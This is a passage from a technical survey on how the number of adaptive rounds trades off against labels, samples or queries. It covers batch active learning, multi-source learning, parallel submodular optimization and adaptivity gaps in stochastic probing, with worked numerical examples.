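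Gentile and colleagues measure how different an example *x* is from those already in the batch with √(*x*ᵀ*A*⁻¹*x*), where *A* is the identity matrix plus the sum of *zz*ᵀ over every example *z* in the batch. When the batch is empty, an example of length 1 has a value of 1. After three copies of that example are added, its value is 0.5, while an example of length 1 at right angles to them still has a value of 1. The calculation doesn't use labels, so the learner can fill a whole batch before requesting any, much as GP-BUCB updates its uncertainty before a trial finishes.

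The method then works in stages:

1. Add the example with the largest value to the batch, recalculate, and repeat until every remaining example is below a threshold.
2. Buy all the labels in the batch and use them to estimate the weights.
3. Find the remaining examples whose estimated score is above 1/2 or below −1/2. Give them the label that the estimate predicts, at no cost, and remove them from the pool.
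4. Halve the threshold and the cut-off for scores, ignoring a slowly changing logarithmic factor, and repeat with the examples that are left. Stop when the pool is about as small as the next batch would be.
5. Train the final classifier on the predicted labels alone. With high probability, these match the labels that the true weights would give, whereas some of the purchased labels are wrong by chance.

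Step 3 handles uncertainty by keeping only examples with doubtful labels in the pool. Step 1 then treats them as equally uncertain and chooses among them for variety.

How many labels this takes depends on how many examples have labels that could go either way with nearly equal probability. Gentile and colleagues assume that the share of examples with a true score between −*s* and *s* is at most *s*^β for small *s*. After *l* stages, at most about *T*/2^(β*l*) of the *T* examples in the pool are left. Halving the threshold quadruples the batch size, so the next stage needs about *d* × 4^*l* labels. These two numbers are equal after log₂(*T*/*d*)/(β + 2) stages, when the learner has used about *d*^(β/(β + 2)) × *T*^(2/(β + 2)) labels. The table gives the results for a million examples with ten features, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

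| β | Stages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no assumption) | 8.3 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 21,500 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 3,200 |

The final classifier is as accurate, up to such factors, as one trained on labels for the whole pool. An easier problem therefore needs fewer labels and fewer stages.

If annotators take only *B* examples at a time, the learner splits a large stage into several batches. A stage of 240 labels, for example, becomes batches of 100, 100 and 40, and the learner retrains only after the third. Even if the learner requests a full last batch, it wastes at most *B* labels per stage. With β = 2 and batches of 100, that adds at most about 420 labels to the 3,200. The batch size can grow in proportion to the total without changing the order of the result. Amin, Cortes and colleagues (2020) found a similar penalty, roughly proportional to the batch size, for learners that receive examples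 in a stream.

Working in batches is much less of a disadvantage here than in searching an ordered list. Because the labels are noisy, the learner needs many of them at each level of precision anyway, and it can request them together. The guarantee depends on the model having the right form, although Gentile and colleagues extend it from linear scores to logistic and some nonlinear models.

### Experiments with different batch sizes

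Researchers have tested batch selection since the early 2000s but have rarely varied the batch size. Of the 17 earlier comparisons that Gonsior and colleagues list, 13 used only one batch size. They ran about 4.6 million combinations of settings, which took 3.6 million hours of processor time. The combinations covered 92 datasets of 100 to 20,000 examples, 28 implementations of selection strategies, three types of model, and batches of 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

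Gonsior and colleagues found that similar batch sizes gave closely matching results, while results from small and large batches differed considerably. The sets of examples chosen with batches of 50 and 100 had a similarity score of 99.1%, probably because most strategies take the top-ranked examples. Very large batches also changed which strategies performed best. The researchers recommend testing at least one very small and one larger batch size, or a batch size of 20 if there is time for only one. They report correlations between results, so the study does not show how many extra labels a larger batch requires.

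In some applications, having only a few rounds may do little harm. Gonsior and colleagues cite a 2023 benchmark by Lu and colleagues in which more than half of the strategies had no significant advantage over random choice. Random choice needs only one round, so a strategy that can't beat it gains nothing from extra rounds.

Two experiments from 2026 found different effects of batch size. *GATTA* (2026) tested batches of 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100 with two types of neural network on CoraML and PubMed, two datasets of scientific papers linked by citations. Larger batches consistently gave worse results. GATTA, a method for improving estimates of uncertainty, also helped less with larger batches, because a large batch includes so many of the ranked examples that their exact order matters less.

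*Diversity-Aware Batch-Mode Active Learning for Efficient Sampling in Data-Driven Constitutive Modeling* (2026) trained models of how materials behave under load, using batches chosen for variety as well as uncertainty. With batches of two to four, accuracy for a given number of queries was almost the same as with one query at a time, and the model needed retraining far less often. This fits the theory that variety prevents waste, but the batches were very small and each result averaged only three runs. A fair test would compare both kinds of selection on the same data with batches of 100.

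### One rule for many data sources

A learner may also have to decide where to collect examples. Suppose 100 hospitals can supply labelled scans, and a diagnostic rule must work well at all of them. The learner may need few scans from hospitals with typical patients and many from an unusual one, but it doesn't know in advance which hospitals are which. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) worked out how the total number of examples needed depends on the number of rounds in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*.

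Let *k* be the number of sources, *d* the VC dimension of the class of rules, and ε the error allowed at each source. Learning from one source takes about *d*/ε examples. If some rule in the class is right at every source, a single round needs about that many from each source, or *dk*/ε in total. With enough rounds, the total falls to about (*d* + *k*)/ε, which *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (2026) reports is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. For 100 hospitals, a VC dimension of 1,000 and an error of 1%, these formulas give 10 million examples with a single round and 110,000 with enough rounds.

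Haghtalab and colleagues use *boosting*, a technique that combines several imperfect rules into a better one. In each round, the learner draws examples from a weighted mixture of the sources and trains a rule on them. It then draws a small sample from every source to test the rule, raises the weight of the sources where the rule did badly, and lowers the weight of the rest. After *r* rounds, the final rule is a majority vote of the *r* rules.

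The number of examples depends on how good each rule must be. Let *p* be the largest share of the sources, by weight, on which a rule may do badly. The number of examples needed to train such a rule is proportional to 1/*p*. According to the theory of boosting, the vote then fails on a share of at most about (2√*p*)^*r* of the sources. A share below 1/*k* means that the vote fails on none of them, so 1/*p* must be about 4 × *k*^(2/*r*). The main term in the total is therefore *k*^(2/*r*) × (*d*/ε) × log *k*. A second term, of order *k*/ε with logarithmic factors, covers the test samples and hardly depends on the number of rounds.

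The table applies this to 100 sources, giving the main term as a multiple of *d*/ε and leaving out constants and logarithms. The last column gives the corresponding factor in the lower bound, *k*^(1/*r*).

| Rounds | Best known method | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 2.2 |

The formula gives no saving in two rounds. The figure for three rounds comes from a different form of boosting. The second rule trains half on sources where the first did well and half on sources where it did badly, and the third trains on sources where the first two differ. The vote of the three rules then fails on at most 3*p*² − 2*p*³ of the sources. With *p* = 1/20, this is 0.7%, less than one source in 100. With log₂ *k* rounds, *k*^(2/*r*) is 4 for any number of sources, so about log *k* rounds are enough to reach the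 near-optimal total.

The lower bound comes from sources at several levels of difficulty, like the arms in Tao and colleagues' proof for teams. Suppose that, of 100 hospitals, one needs 1,000 examples, ten need 100 each and the other 89 need 10 each. The learner can't tell whether a hospital is easy or hard until it has about as many examples from it as that hospital needs. With three rounds, it can take 10 examples from every hospital, 100 from each of the 11 that need more, and 1,000 from the hardest, for a total of 3,100. With two rounds, it has to skip a step, so it can either take 100 from every hospital and then 1,000 from the hardest, for a total of 11,000, or take 10 from every hospital and then 1,000 from each of the 11, for a total of 12,000. With one round, it has to take 1,000 from every hospital, for a total of 100,000.

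With *r* + 1 levels of difficulty, the same argument shows that, for some class of rules, learning in *r* rounds takes at least on the order of *d* × *k*^(1/*r*)/(ε × *r* × log² *k*) examples. The theorem holds for up to order log *k* rounds, provided *d* is at least of order *k* × log *k*, or slightly more when *r* is close to log *k*. So reaching a near-optimal total number of examples takes at least on the order of log *k*/log log *k* rounds. For 100 sources, the divisor *r* × log² *k* is larger than *k*^(1/*r*) with two or more rounds, so the theorem is informative only for much larger *k*.

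Far less is certain when no single rule is right for every source, as when two hospitals label similar scans differently. The near-optimal total is then about (*d* + *k*)/ε² examples, and an earlier method reached it in on the order of log(*k*)/ε² rounds, or about 46,000 for 100 sources and an error of 1%. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce the number of rounds by labeling examples in advance. Whenever a source's weight grows too large for the examples already labeled, the learner labels enough for a weight several times as high. A weight can grow by a constant factor only about log *k* times before it reaches its maximum, so there are at most on the order of *k* × log *k* rounds, or 460 in this example. A refined version takes about √*k* rounds, though with large logarithmic factors.

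Haghtalab and colleagues also give evidence that this approach cannot get down to log *k* rounds. They study an abstract version of the problem, in which the learner can use its examples only to fit rules to weighted mixtures of the sources and to measure each rule's error on each source. When the permitted error is at most of order 1/*k*, any such method that keeps the total number of examples near the optimum needs a number of rounds that grows as a power of *k*. It is an open question whether a method that uses the examples differently could need only a fixed power of log(*k*/ε) rounds.

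## Choosing a set with diminishing returns: submodular maximization

A learner gains less from a new label when it already has many, and a sensor adds less to a network that already covers the surrounding area. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 possible positions for air-quality sensors and a budget for 50. To evaluate a set, the engineer simulates or builds the network and measures how much of the city it covers. There are about 10⁸⁵ possible sets of 50.

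A function of sets is *submodular* if an element's *marginal contribution*, the amount it adds to the value of a set, never grows as the set grows. In symbols, if *T* contains *S* and *e* is outside *T*, then *f*(*S* ∪ {*e*}) − *f*(*S*) is at least *f*(*T* ∪ {*e*}) − *f*(*T*). Coverage is also *monotone*, because an extra sensor never reduces it. Some realistic functions are not submodular. If two sensors can locate a gas leak only together, the second adds more than it would alone, and guarantees for submodular functions do not apply.

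### The greedy method and its *k* rounds

The standard way to choose *k* of *n* elements is the greedy algorithm. In each round, the experimenter tests every remaining element together with those already chosen, and adds the one that contributes most. Choosing 50 positions out of 1,000 takes 50 rounds and 48,775 queries.

For a monotone function, the greedy set has at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Adding all *k* elements of the best set to the current set would close the gap between their values. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each of those elements alone add up to at least the whole gap, so at least one element closes 1/*k* of it or more. Greedy picks the element with the largest gain, so each round leaves at most 1 − 1/*k* of the gap. After *k* rounds, at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/*e*. Nemhauser and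 Wolsey proved in 1978 that no method with polynomially many queries can guarantee a larger share, however many rounds it has.

Testing each element on its own would take only one round, but it would not show which elements overlap. Suppose that position A covers ten streets, B covers nine of the same ten, and C covers five others. A and B have the best individual scores, but together they cover only ten streets, while A and C cover 15. The engineer could test every pair in one round if there were only two sensors to place, but with 50 sensors the engineer has to learn about overlaps in stages.

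Until 2018, every known method that guaranteed a constant share of the optimum needed at least *k* rounds, and *k* can be proportional to *n*. The only known lower bound was that one round is not enough.

### Discarding weak elements in bulk

Balkanski and Singer showed that on the order of log *n* rounds are enough to get almost a third of the optimum. Their algorithm builds a solution from up to *r* blocks of *k*/*r* elements, and keeps a pool of elements that might still be useful. If OPT is the best possible value, it works like this:

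1. Draw many random blocks from the pool and evaluate each one together with the elements already chosen.
2. If the average block adds at least OPT/(3*r*), add the best of the sampled blocks to the solution.
3. If the average block adds less, estimate how much each element contributes to a random block. Discard every element whose contribution is below a threshold slightly above OPT/(3*k*).
4. Repeat until the solution has *k* elements, or until the solution and the pool together have no more than *k*. In the second case, take them all.

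The experimenter does not know OPT, but it lies between the value of the best single element and *k* times that value. The algorithm therefore tries a series of guesses in this range in parallel, each slightly larger than the last.

The pool shrinks quickly because few of its elements can be above the threshold when the average block adds little. Suppose the threshold is 5% above OPT/(3*k*), and a share *q* of the pool is above it. A random block then contains *qk*/*r* of these elements on average, and adds at least 1.05 × *q* × OPT/(3*r*). Step 3 applies only if the average block adds less than OPT/(3*r*), so *q* must be below 1/1.05, and the algorithm discards almost 5% of the pool. At that rate, 283 discards would reduce a million elements to one. In general, the number of discards is proportional to log *n*.

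Each discard can also lose up to about as much value as one block adds. To keep the total loss small, *r* has to be several times the number of discards, so *r* is also of order log *n*.

A solution made of *r* blocks is worth about *r* × OPT/(3*r*), or a third of the optimum. If the algorithm instead ends by discarding, the lost members of the best set were worth at most about OPT/3 plus the value of the final solution. Twice the final solution's value is therefore at least about 2OPT/3, so the solution is again worth at least about a third of OPT. Changing the threshold would improve one of these bounds and worsen the other.

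Many functions are easier than the worst case. Balkanski and Singer proved in *Approximation Guarantees for Adaptive Sampling* (2018) that the share of the optimum rises to almost a half under mild conditions on how fast returns diminish, and approaches one as the elements become more alike.

### Matching the greedy guarantee

Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer then raised the guaranteed share to almost 1 − 1/*e*, still using on the order of log *n* rounds. Each block now has to add nearly 1/*r* of the remaining gap, just as each element the greedy algorithm picks adds 1/*k* of it. After *r* blocks, about 1/*e* of the original gap is left.

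The threshold now falls as the gap shrinks, so an element that was too weak early on may be good enough later. A simple version restores the full pool before every block. It has about log *n* blocks, with up to log *n* discards for each, so it takes on the order of log² *n* rounds. The faster version restores the pool only after the solution has closed a further ε/20 of the gap, where ε is the permitted shortfall from 1 − 1/*e*. It needs to restore the pool at most 20/ε times, with on the order of log *n* discards in between.

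Both algorithms use far more queries than the greedy method. An element typically contributes about OPT/*k*, and the number of random samples needed to estimate such a small amount grows as *k*². Estimating the contributions of all *n* elements therefore takes on the order of *n* × *k*² queries per round, ignoring logarithms.

*Submodular Maximization with Nearly Optimal Approximation, Adaptivity and Query Complexity* (Fahrbach, Mirrokni and Zadimoghaddam, 2018) reduced this to a constant number of queries per element over the whole run. Its algorithm sets a threshold and discards every element that contributes less. It then puts the remaining candidates in random order and looks for how large a block it can add before a noticeable share of further candidates would fall below the threshold. It can test many block sizes at once, because each test only checks how often a random candidate reaches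 the threshold, which takes a number of samples that does not depend on *k*.

The algorithm adds a block of the size it has found. A fixed share of the other candidates is then expected to fall below the threshold, and the next round discards them. Once no candidates are left, the algorithm lowers the threshold and starts again. The pool shrinks geometrically, so the total number of queries is proportional to *n*.

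| Method | Share of the optimum | Rounds | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 − 1/*e* | *k* | *nk* |
| Balkanski and Singer | almost 1/3 | log *n* | *nk*² |
| Balkanski and colleagues | almost 1 − 1/*e* | log *n* | *nk*² |
| Ene and Nguyen | almost 1 − 1/*e* | log *n* | *n* × a power of log *n* |
| Fahrbach and colleagues | almost 1 − 1/*e* | log *n* | *n* |

The table leaves out constants, factors that depend on ε and, in the two rows with *nk*², logarithms.

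### Layers that look alike

Balkanski and Singer also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a constant share of the optimum in far fewer than log *n* rounds. They hide the best set, *L*\*, inside a series of layers, each much smaller than the one before. For 10¹² elements and two rounds, the outermost layer contains nearly all the elements, the next has 10⁸, the next 10⁴, and *L*\* has 100.

The value of a set rises with the number of elements from each layer, but only up to a cap for every layer except *L*\*. An experimenter can therefore tell a layer apart from *L*\* only with a query that contains enough of that layer's elements to reach the cap. Queries of more than about 80,000 elements do not help, because all sets that large have the same value. A smaller query, chosen without knowing the layers, contains at most about eight elements from the second layer and hardly any from deeper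 ones, which is too few to reach the cap. The first round can reveal only the outermost layer.

In the second round, the experimenter can leave that layer out and sample from the other 10⁸ elements. A query of 80,000 then contains about eight elements from the third layer, so this round reveals only the second layer. After two rounds, about 10,100 elements still look alike. If the experimenter picks 100 of them, about one will belong to *L*\*.

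With *r* rounds, the share of the optimum that an algorithm can guarantee is at most *n*^(−1/(2*r* + 2)) × (*r* + 3) × log² *n*. This bound is useful only for enormous problems. With one round and a million elements, it is above 1 and so rules nothing out. It falls below 1 only at around 10¹⁵ elements. The theorem shows how the number of rounds must grow with *n*, but it does not prove that an engineer with 1,000 sensor positions needs several rounds.

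After about log *n*/log log *n* rounds, an algorithm can peel away all the layers of this construction and find the best set exactly. The construction therefore does not show how many rounds are needed to get close to 1 − 1/*e*. Li, Liu and Vondrák (2020), in *A Polynomial Lower Bound on Adaptive Complexity of Submodular Maximization*, proved that the guarantee after *r* rounds falls short of 1 − 1/*e* by at least order min(1/*r*, log² *n*/*r*³), for *r* up to a small power of *n*.

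Their layers only halve in size from one to the next, so there can be many more of them. A random query now contains many elements from deep layers, so these elements are no longer too rare to detect. Instead, the function treats two neighbouring layers identically as long as a query contains twice as many elements from the larger one. A query chosen without knowing the layers has almost exactly this ratio, so the two layers look alike.

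Sets with a different ratio lose value roughly in proportion to the square of the imbalance. Taking elements from the first layer also counts as an imbalance, so every solution has some imbalance. After *r* rounds, the algorithm has identified *r* layers and can spread the imbalance among them, but in suitable units the total is at least 1/2. The loss is smallest when each layer gets 1/(2*r*). The squares then add up to *r* × 1/(4*r*²) = 1/(4*r*), which gives the shortfall of order 1/*r*.

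Halving the layer size each time allows only about log *n* layers. With more rounds than that, the layers have to shrink more slowly, which reduces the penalty and gives the second expression, log² *n*/*r*³. This proof also concerns very large problems, since it neglects errors of order *n*^(−1/24), which is 0.56 for a million elements.

To get within ε of 1 − 1/*e*, an algorithm therefore needs at least on the order of 1/ε rounds, as long as ε is not much smaller than 1/log *n*. The best known methods use on the order of log *n*/ε². Nobody has closed this gap, but the lower bound means that no method can approach the greedy guarantee in a fixed number of rounds.

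### No limit on the size of the set

If a set may have any size, the full set is best for a monotone function. The problem is harder when extra elements can reduce the value. Suppose a network has one-way links, and the value of a set of nodes is the number of links that lead from inside it to outside. If a coin toss decides whether each node is in the set, each link counts with probability 1/4, so the set's value is on average at least a quarter of the maximum. This bound holds for every nonnegative submodular function, and choosing the random set requires no queries.

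With polynomially many queries, a method can guarantee at most 1/2 of the optimal value, and this share is achievable. *Unconstrained Submodular Maximization with Constant Adaptive Complexity* (2018) gives a method that gets within ε of 1/2 in about 1/ε rounds, regardless of the number of elements. Such methods start with an empty set and a full set, then add elements to the first and remove elements from the second until the two are the same.

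Li and colleagues proved that getting close to half the optimum takes many rounds only for functions on which a random set already does well. If a random set averages a share 1/2 − δ of the optimum, on the order of 1/δ² rounds are enough to get more than half. So no function can both prevent every method from getting more than half the optimum and require many rounds to get close to half.

A random choice of sets can fail by bad luck, so researchers also asked whether some fixed list of sets always includes a good one. In *Universal set families for maximization of nonnegative submodular and XOS functions* (September 2026), Chekuri, Ueltzen and Vondrák built such a list by numbering the elements in binary. For each digit, the list contains the set of elements with a 0 in that position and the set with a 1. For a million elements this makes 40 sets, and the best of them has at least 1/40 of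 the maximum value.

Two months later, Adamczyk, Ueltzen and Vondrák (2026), in *Optimal universal sets for submodular functions*, constructed a list of polynomial size whose best set is within ε of a quarter of the maximum. They found the construction with the help of OpenAI's ChatGPT-6 Astra. Their construction represents the elements as nearly perpendicular arrows in a space of about log *n*/ε² dimensions. Each plane through the origin defines a set, which contains the elements whose arrows lie on one side of the plane. The list consists of the sets defined by a fine grid of planes.

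No fixed list of polynomial size can guarantee more than a quarter. Suppose every node in a hidden half of a network links to every node in the other half, and there are no other links. Any set chosen in advance will probably contain about the same share *p* of the nodes in each half, so it will capture about *p* × (1 − *p*) of the links, which is at most a quarter. An experimenter who can use the results to pick a set that was not on the list can do much better. Testing each node separately shows which nodes the links start from, and the set of those nodes captures every link.

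### Minimization needs far more rounds

A manufacturer choosing which products to make, when several can share the same tools, wants to minimize the cost of the tools minus the revenue, which is also a submodular function. Minimization is easier than maximization in one respect, because polynomially many queries are enough to find the exact minimum, but those queries need far more rounds.

*Improved Lower Bounds for Submodular Function Minimization* (2022) proves that an algorithm with *n*^*C* queries per round needs at least *n*/(2*C* × log₂ *n*) rounds to minimize some submodular functions. That is about 25 rounds for 1,000 elements and a million queries per round, and about 12,500 for a million elements and 10¹² queries per round. The hard function divides the elements into parts that an algorithm can solve only one after another. The formula corresponds to parts of about 2*C* × log₂ *n*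 elements, each with *n*^(2*C*) subsets, far too many to test in one round.

*A Polynomial Lower Bound on the Number of Rounds for Parallel Submodular Function Minimization* (2021) shows that the number of rounds needed for minimization grows as a power of *n* even with 2^(*n*^(1 − δ)) queries per round, for any δ above zero. An experimenter who can test all 2^*n* sets at once needs only one round. The paper's construction also gives lower bounds for finding an approximate minimum, so the contrast with maximization is not due only to requiring an exact answer.

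Functions that take only a few different values are an exception. If the values are whole numbers between −*M* and *M*, *Parallel Submodular Function Minimization* (2023) gives a method that takes two rounds and on the order of *n*^(*M* + 1) queries. For 1,000 elements, this means about a million queries when *M* is 1 and 10¹² when *M* is 3. A second method, based on parallel convex optimization, takes about *n*^(1/3) × *M*^(2/3) rounds and *n*² × *M*² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors.

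### Limited sets whose value can fall

Maximization is harder when there is a limit of *k* elements and extra elements can reduce the value. The ordinary greedy method then guarantees no constant share of the best possible value, because an early choice can reduce the value of everything added later. *Non-monotone Submodular Maximization in Exponentially Fewer Iterations* (Balkanski, Breuer and Singer, 2018) reached a share of almost 1/(2*e*), or 18%, using on the order of log² *n* rounds. In 2020, Ene and Nguyen doubled this to 1/*e*, or 37%, with about log *n* rounds. However, their algorithm works with a continuous version of the function, and estimating it takes on the order of *k*² × *n* × log² *n* queries.

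Chen, Chen and Kuhnle (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached the same 1/*e* with on the order of *n* × log *n* × log *k* queries and log *n* × log *k* rounds. A simpler version of their method guarantees almost a quarter of the optimum. It builds two separate sets, *A* and *B*, adding elements to them in turn. An element can reduce the value of only the set it joins, so if *O* is the best set, *f*(*O* ∪ *A*) + *f*(*O* ∪ *B*) is at least *f*(*O*). Because every choice was greedy, that sum is at most about 2*f*(*A*) + 2*f*(*B*). The better of *A* and *B* therefore has at least about a quarter of the optimal value. The parallel version adds blocks of equal size to both sets instead of single elements.

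Chen and colleagues compared their two algorithms with four others on two tasks: dividing a network so that as many links as possible cross between the parts, and choosing which users of a social network to target for the most revenue. They used a random graph with 99,997 nodes and real networks from GitHub (37,700 nodes), Twitch (168,114) and Google's web data (875,713). On the random graph, the two new algorithms found the best solutions. On the Twitch network, they performed better than the others when *k* was large, and the simpler one used the fewest queries. Two of the older algorithms, whose number of rounds grows only with log *n*, used fewer rounds than either of the new ones.

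The tests measured queries and rounds but not running time, so they do not show how much faster the algorithms would be on real parallel hardware. Chen and colleagues name FAST (2020) and LS+PGB (2021) as practical algorithms for monotone functions. Both have nearly the same guarantee as the greedy algorithm and need a nearly linear number of queries. Li and colleagues report that FAST outperformed the theoretically best methods in practice, even though its proven bound on the number of rounds is slightly higher.

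### Polynomially many physical experiments

Balkanski and Singer list experimental design among the applications of their model. Their theorem includes explicit constants, so we can calculate what it would require to choose 50 sensor positions out of 1,000. With ε at 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, it allows about 6,300 rounds of 200 billion samples each and guarantees 23% of the optimum. The greedy method guarantees 63% with 50 rounds of at most 1,000 queries each.

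These constants come from a proof, and working versions use far fewer samples. For one of the older algorithms they tested, Chen and colleagues used 100 samples to make an estimate that would take several thousand by Fahrbach and colleagues' formula for the monotone case. But log *n* rounds are an improvement only if *k* is much larger than log *n* times the constants. A program that selects 100,000 of a million data points may well benefit, since the greedy method would need 100,000 rounds, but few laboratories have to choose so many things at once.

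An experimenter who wants fewer than 50 rounds could add the best pair of positions each time. The argument for the greedy guarantee also works for pairs, so 25 rounds are enough to reach 63% of the optimum. But the first round tests 499,500 pairs, and all 25 rounds together take about 12 million queries, around 240 times as many as adding single positions. Adding the best three at a time takes 17 rounds, with up to 166 million queries in each. Both query counts are polynomial in *n*. The length of the fixed list that Adamczyk and colleagues constructed is also polynomial in *n*, but with ε at 0.1 its exponent is on the order of 230.

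Feature selection is a more realistic use for large batches, because a computing cluster can perform a million short training runs far more easily than a city can build a million sensor networks. In Fahrbach and colleagues' example, each query trains a model on a chosen set of input variables and measures its accuracy, and many queries can run at once. For some types of model, this accuracy is submodular.

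The model also assumes that every query returns the exact value of a set. With 50 sensors, a typical position adds about 2% of the total. If repeated measurements of the same network vary by 5% of the total, reducing the error to 0.2%, a tenth of what a typical position adds, takes about 625 measurements. A single greedy round over 1,000 positions would then take more than 600,000 measurements.

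## Stochastic probing: how much a fixed plan loses to an adaptive one

Suppose an engineer knows what each sensor would cover if it worked, but some sensors are faulty. The engineer can calculate the value of any set of working sensors and needs tests only to find out which ones work. This is an example of *stochastic probing*, in which each element has a known chance of being *active*, independently of the others, and only a test, or *probe*, shows whether it is. Only active elements count towards the value. The adaptivity gap measures how much value a fixed plan can lose compared with an adaptive one when probing is limited, for example by a maximum number of probes.

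Gupta, Nagarajan and Singla (2016), in *Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Probing*, give the example of a company that emails introductory offers, hoping that the recipients will influence others in their network. Some addresses are out of date, and the company may try only a limited number. If one address is active, the company has little reason to try another that probably belongs to the same person. Under a fixed plan, the company must decide whether to include the second address before it knows whether the first is active.

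A small example shows where the loss comes from. One need is worth 2, another is worth 0.6, and the experimenter may make two probes. Element A covers the whole first need but is active only half the time. Elements B and C are always active; B covers half of the first need, and C covers the second need.

| Plan | Value if A is active | Value if A is inactive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
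| A and C | 2.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| B and C | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| A, then C if A is active or B if it is not | 2.6 | 1 | 1.8 |

The best fixed plan yields 1.6 and the adaptive plan 1.8, a ratio of 1.125. The adaptive plan does better because it uses B only when B can cover something A did not.

### Following a random path

An adaptive plan is a decision tree, in which each result determines the next probe. With 50 yes-or-no probes, the tree can have about 10¹⁵ branching points, so even writing down the best plan may be impossible. Gupta and colleagues turn any such tree into a fixed plan:

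1. Start at the top of the tree. Instead of probing the first element, simulate its result at random, using its known chance of being active.
2. Follow the branch for the simulated result, simulate the next element's result, and continue to the end of the path.
3. Probe all the elements on that path in a single round.

The path satisfies the limits on probing because the adaptive plan could have followed it too. In the small example, the path is either A with C or A with B, depending on a coin toss, and the average value is 1.55. At least one path must do as well as the average, so a good average proves that a good fixed plan exists.

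If the value is submodular and extra elements never reduce it, this average is at least half the value of the adaptive plan. Each element on the path has two results, a simulated one that determines the route and a real one that determines the fixed plan's value. A player who received every element active in either result would have at least the adaptive plan's value on average, because the simulated results follow the same probabilities as the adaptive plan and so are worth as much by themselves.

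We can count the player's gains one element at a time. The choice of element depends only on earlier simulated results, so the element's real and simulated results are equally likely to be active. Each would add the same amount, on average, to what the player already holds. Because returns diminish, the two together add at most twice that amount, so the real results contribute at least half of the player's total on average. The fixed plan has only the real results, so at every step it holds a subset of the player's elements. By diminishing returns again, each real result adds at least as much to the plan's value as to the player's.

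Gupta and colleagues proved that the ratio is at most 3 by a more complicated induction, and *(Near) Optimal Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Multi-Value Probing* lowered this bound to 2 with the two-results argument. The argument also works when a probe has more than two possible results. The limits on probing can take almost any form, including a maximum travel distance for a robot that collects items, as long as the experimenter may stop early.

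### How large the gap can be

The table gives the largest possible ratio for several kinds of value, where *n* is the number of elements. Orders of growth leave out constants.

| Value of the active elements | Limits on probing | Adaptivity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Submodular, never falls | Matroid | *e*/(*e* − 1), or about 1.58 |
| Submodular, never falls | Any that allow stopping early | 2 |
| Submodular, can fall | Any that allow stopping early | At most 40 |
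| Number of pairs in the best matching | Any that allow stopping early | At most 4 |
| Largest of *W* weighted sums | Any that allow stopping early | At most order log *W* |
| Symmetric norm | Any that allow every subset of an allowed set | At most order log *n* |
| Any monotone norm | Any that allow every subset of an allowed set | About log² *n* |

Under a *matroid* constraint, an experimenter can always enlarge a smaller allowed set with some element of a larger one. Limits on the total number of probes or on the number in each category are matroid constraints. Suppose a company wants a working contact in each of 100 cities. It has 10,000 addresses per city, each with a 1% chance of being active, and may try 10,000 in total. With the best fixed plan, the company tries 100 addresses in each city and finds a contact in about 63 cities. With an adaptive plan, it tries addresses in one city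 until it finds a contact, then moves to the next, and covers about 96 cities on average. As the numbers grow, the ratio of the adaptive result to the fixed one approaches *e*/(*e* − 1).

A few rounds recover only part of this difference. With two rounds, the company can try 57 addresses in every city and then divide the remaining 4,300 tries among the cities without a contact, which raises the average to about 74 cities. A third round raises it to about 79.

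Asadpour and Nazerzadeh proved that the gap is never larger than this under a matroid constraint. *Submodular Dominance and Applications* (Qiu and Singla, 2022) extended their proof to other constraints. The fixed plan probes each element with the same probability as the adaptive plan, but ignores all results. If it picked elements independently, it would keep at least 1 − 1/*e* of the value. For example, suppose any of ten elements can cover a need, and the adaptive plan always picks exactly one of them, each with probability 1/10. A plan that picked each element independently with probability 1/10 would include at least one of them 65% of the time. Independent picks could break the limits on probing. Under a matroid constraint, however, the experimenter can draw allowed sets with the same probabilities for each element, so that including one element makes others less likely. This reduces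 overlap, so the value is at least as high as with independent picks.

Limits on the order of probes can raise the gap to 2. Suppose a prospector digs once a day, either at the present site or at a new one, and each dig has a 1% chance of success. Only the first success at each site earns a payment. The payment is 1 for a site started on the first day, and each day of delay in starting a site lowers its payment by 1%. Every fixed schedule earns 1 on average. For example, staying at the first site forever eventually earns 1, and moving every day earns an average of 0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ...) = 1. A prospector who moves only after a success earns 1 from the first site and an average of 0.99 from all later sites combined. The total is 1.99, and it approaches 2 as the chance of success per dig shrinks.

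The matching row applies to kidney exchange, where an expensive test shows whether two participants are compatible, and each participant can be in only one pair. Because the number of pairs in the best matching is not submodular, the proof compares both plans with one that accepts compatible pairs greedily. That plan loses a factor of two, and the random path loses another.

A small gap is useful only if the experimenter can find a good fixed plan. If the value is submodular and never falls, the average value of a fixed set is also submodular, so the greedy algorithm applies. With a limit on the number of probes, it achieves at least 1 − 1/*e* of the value of the best fixed plan, and therefore at least (1 − 1/*e*)², or about 40%, of the value of the best adaptive one. The algorithm takes many rounds, but the experimenter can run them all on a computer before making any probes, using the known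 probabilities to estimate the averages.

### When elements are useful only together

The constant limits fail when an element's value depends on finding others that complement it. An example is a tree of paths with ten levels and ten branches at every junction. Each branch contains a prize worth 1 with probability 1/10. The experimenter may choose one route from top to bottom and probe all the branches at every junction along it, 100 probes in all. The value is the largest number of prizes on any single route.

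At each junction, an adaptive experimenter probes the ten branches and follows one that contains a prize, if there is one. The chance of finding one is 65%, so ten levels yield about 6.5 prizes. A fixed plan must choose its route in advance, and that route contains one prize on average. The plan also probes side branches, but a route that turns off into one of them immediately leaves the probed area, so it gains at most one more prize, and the plan's average is at most 2.

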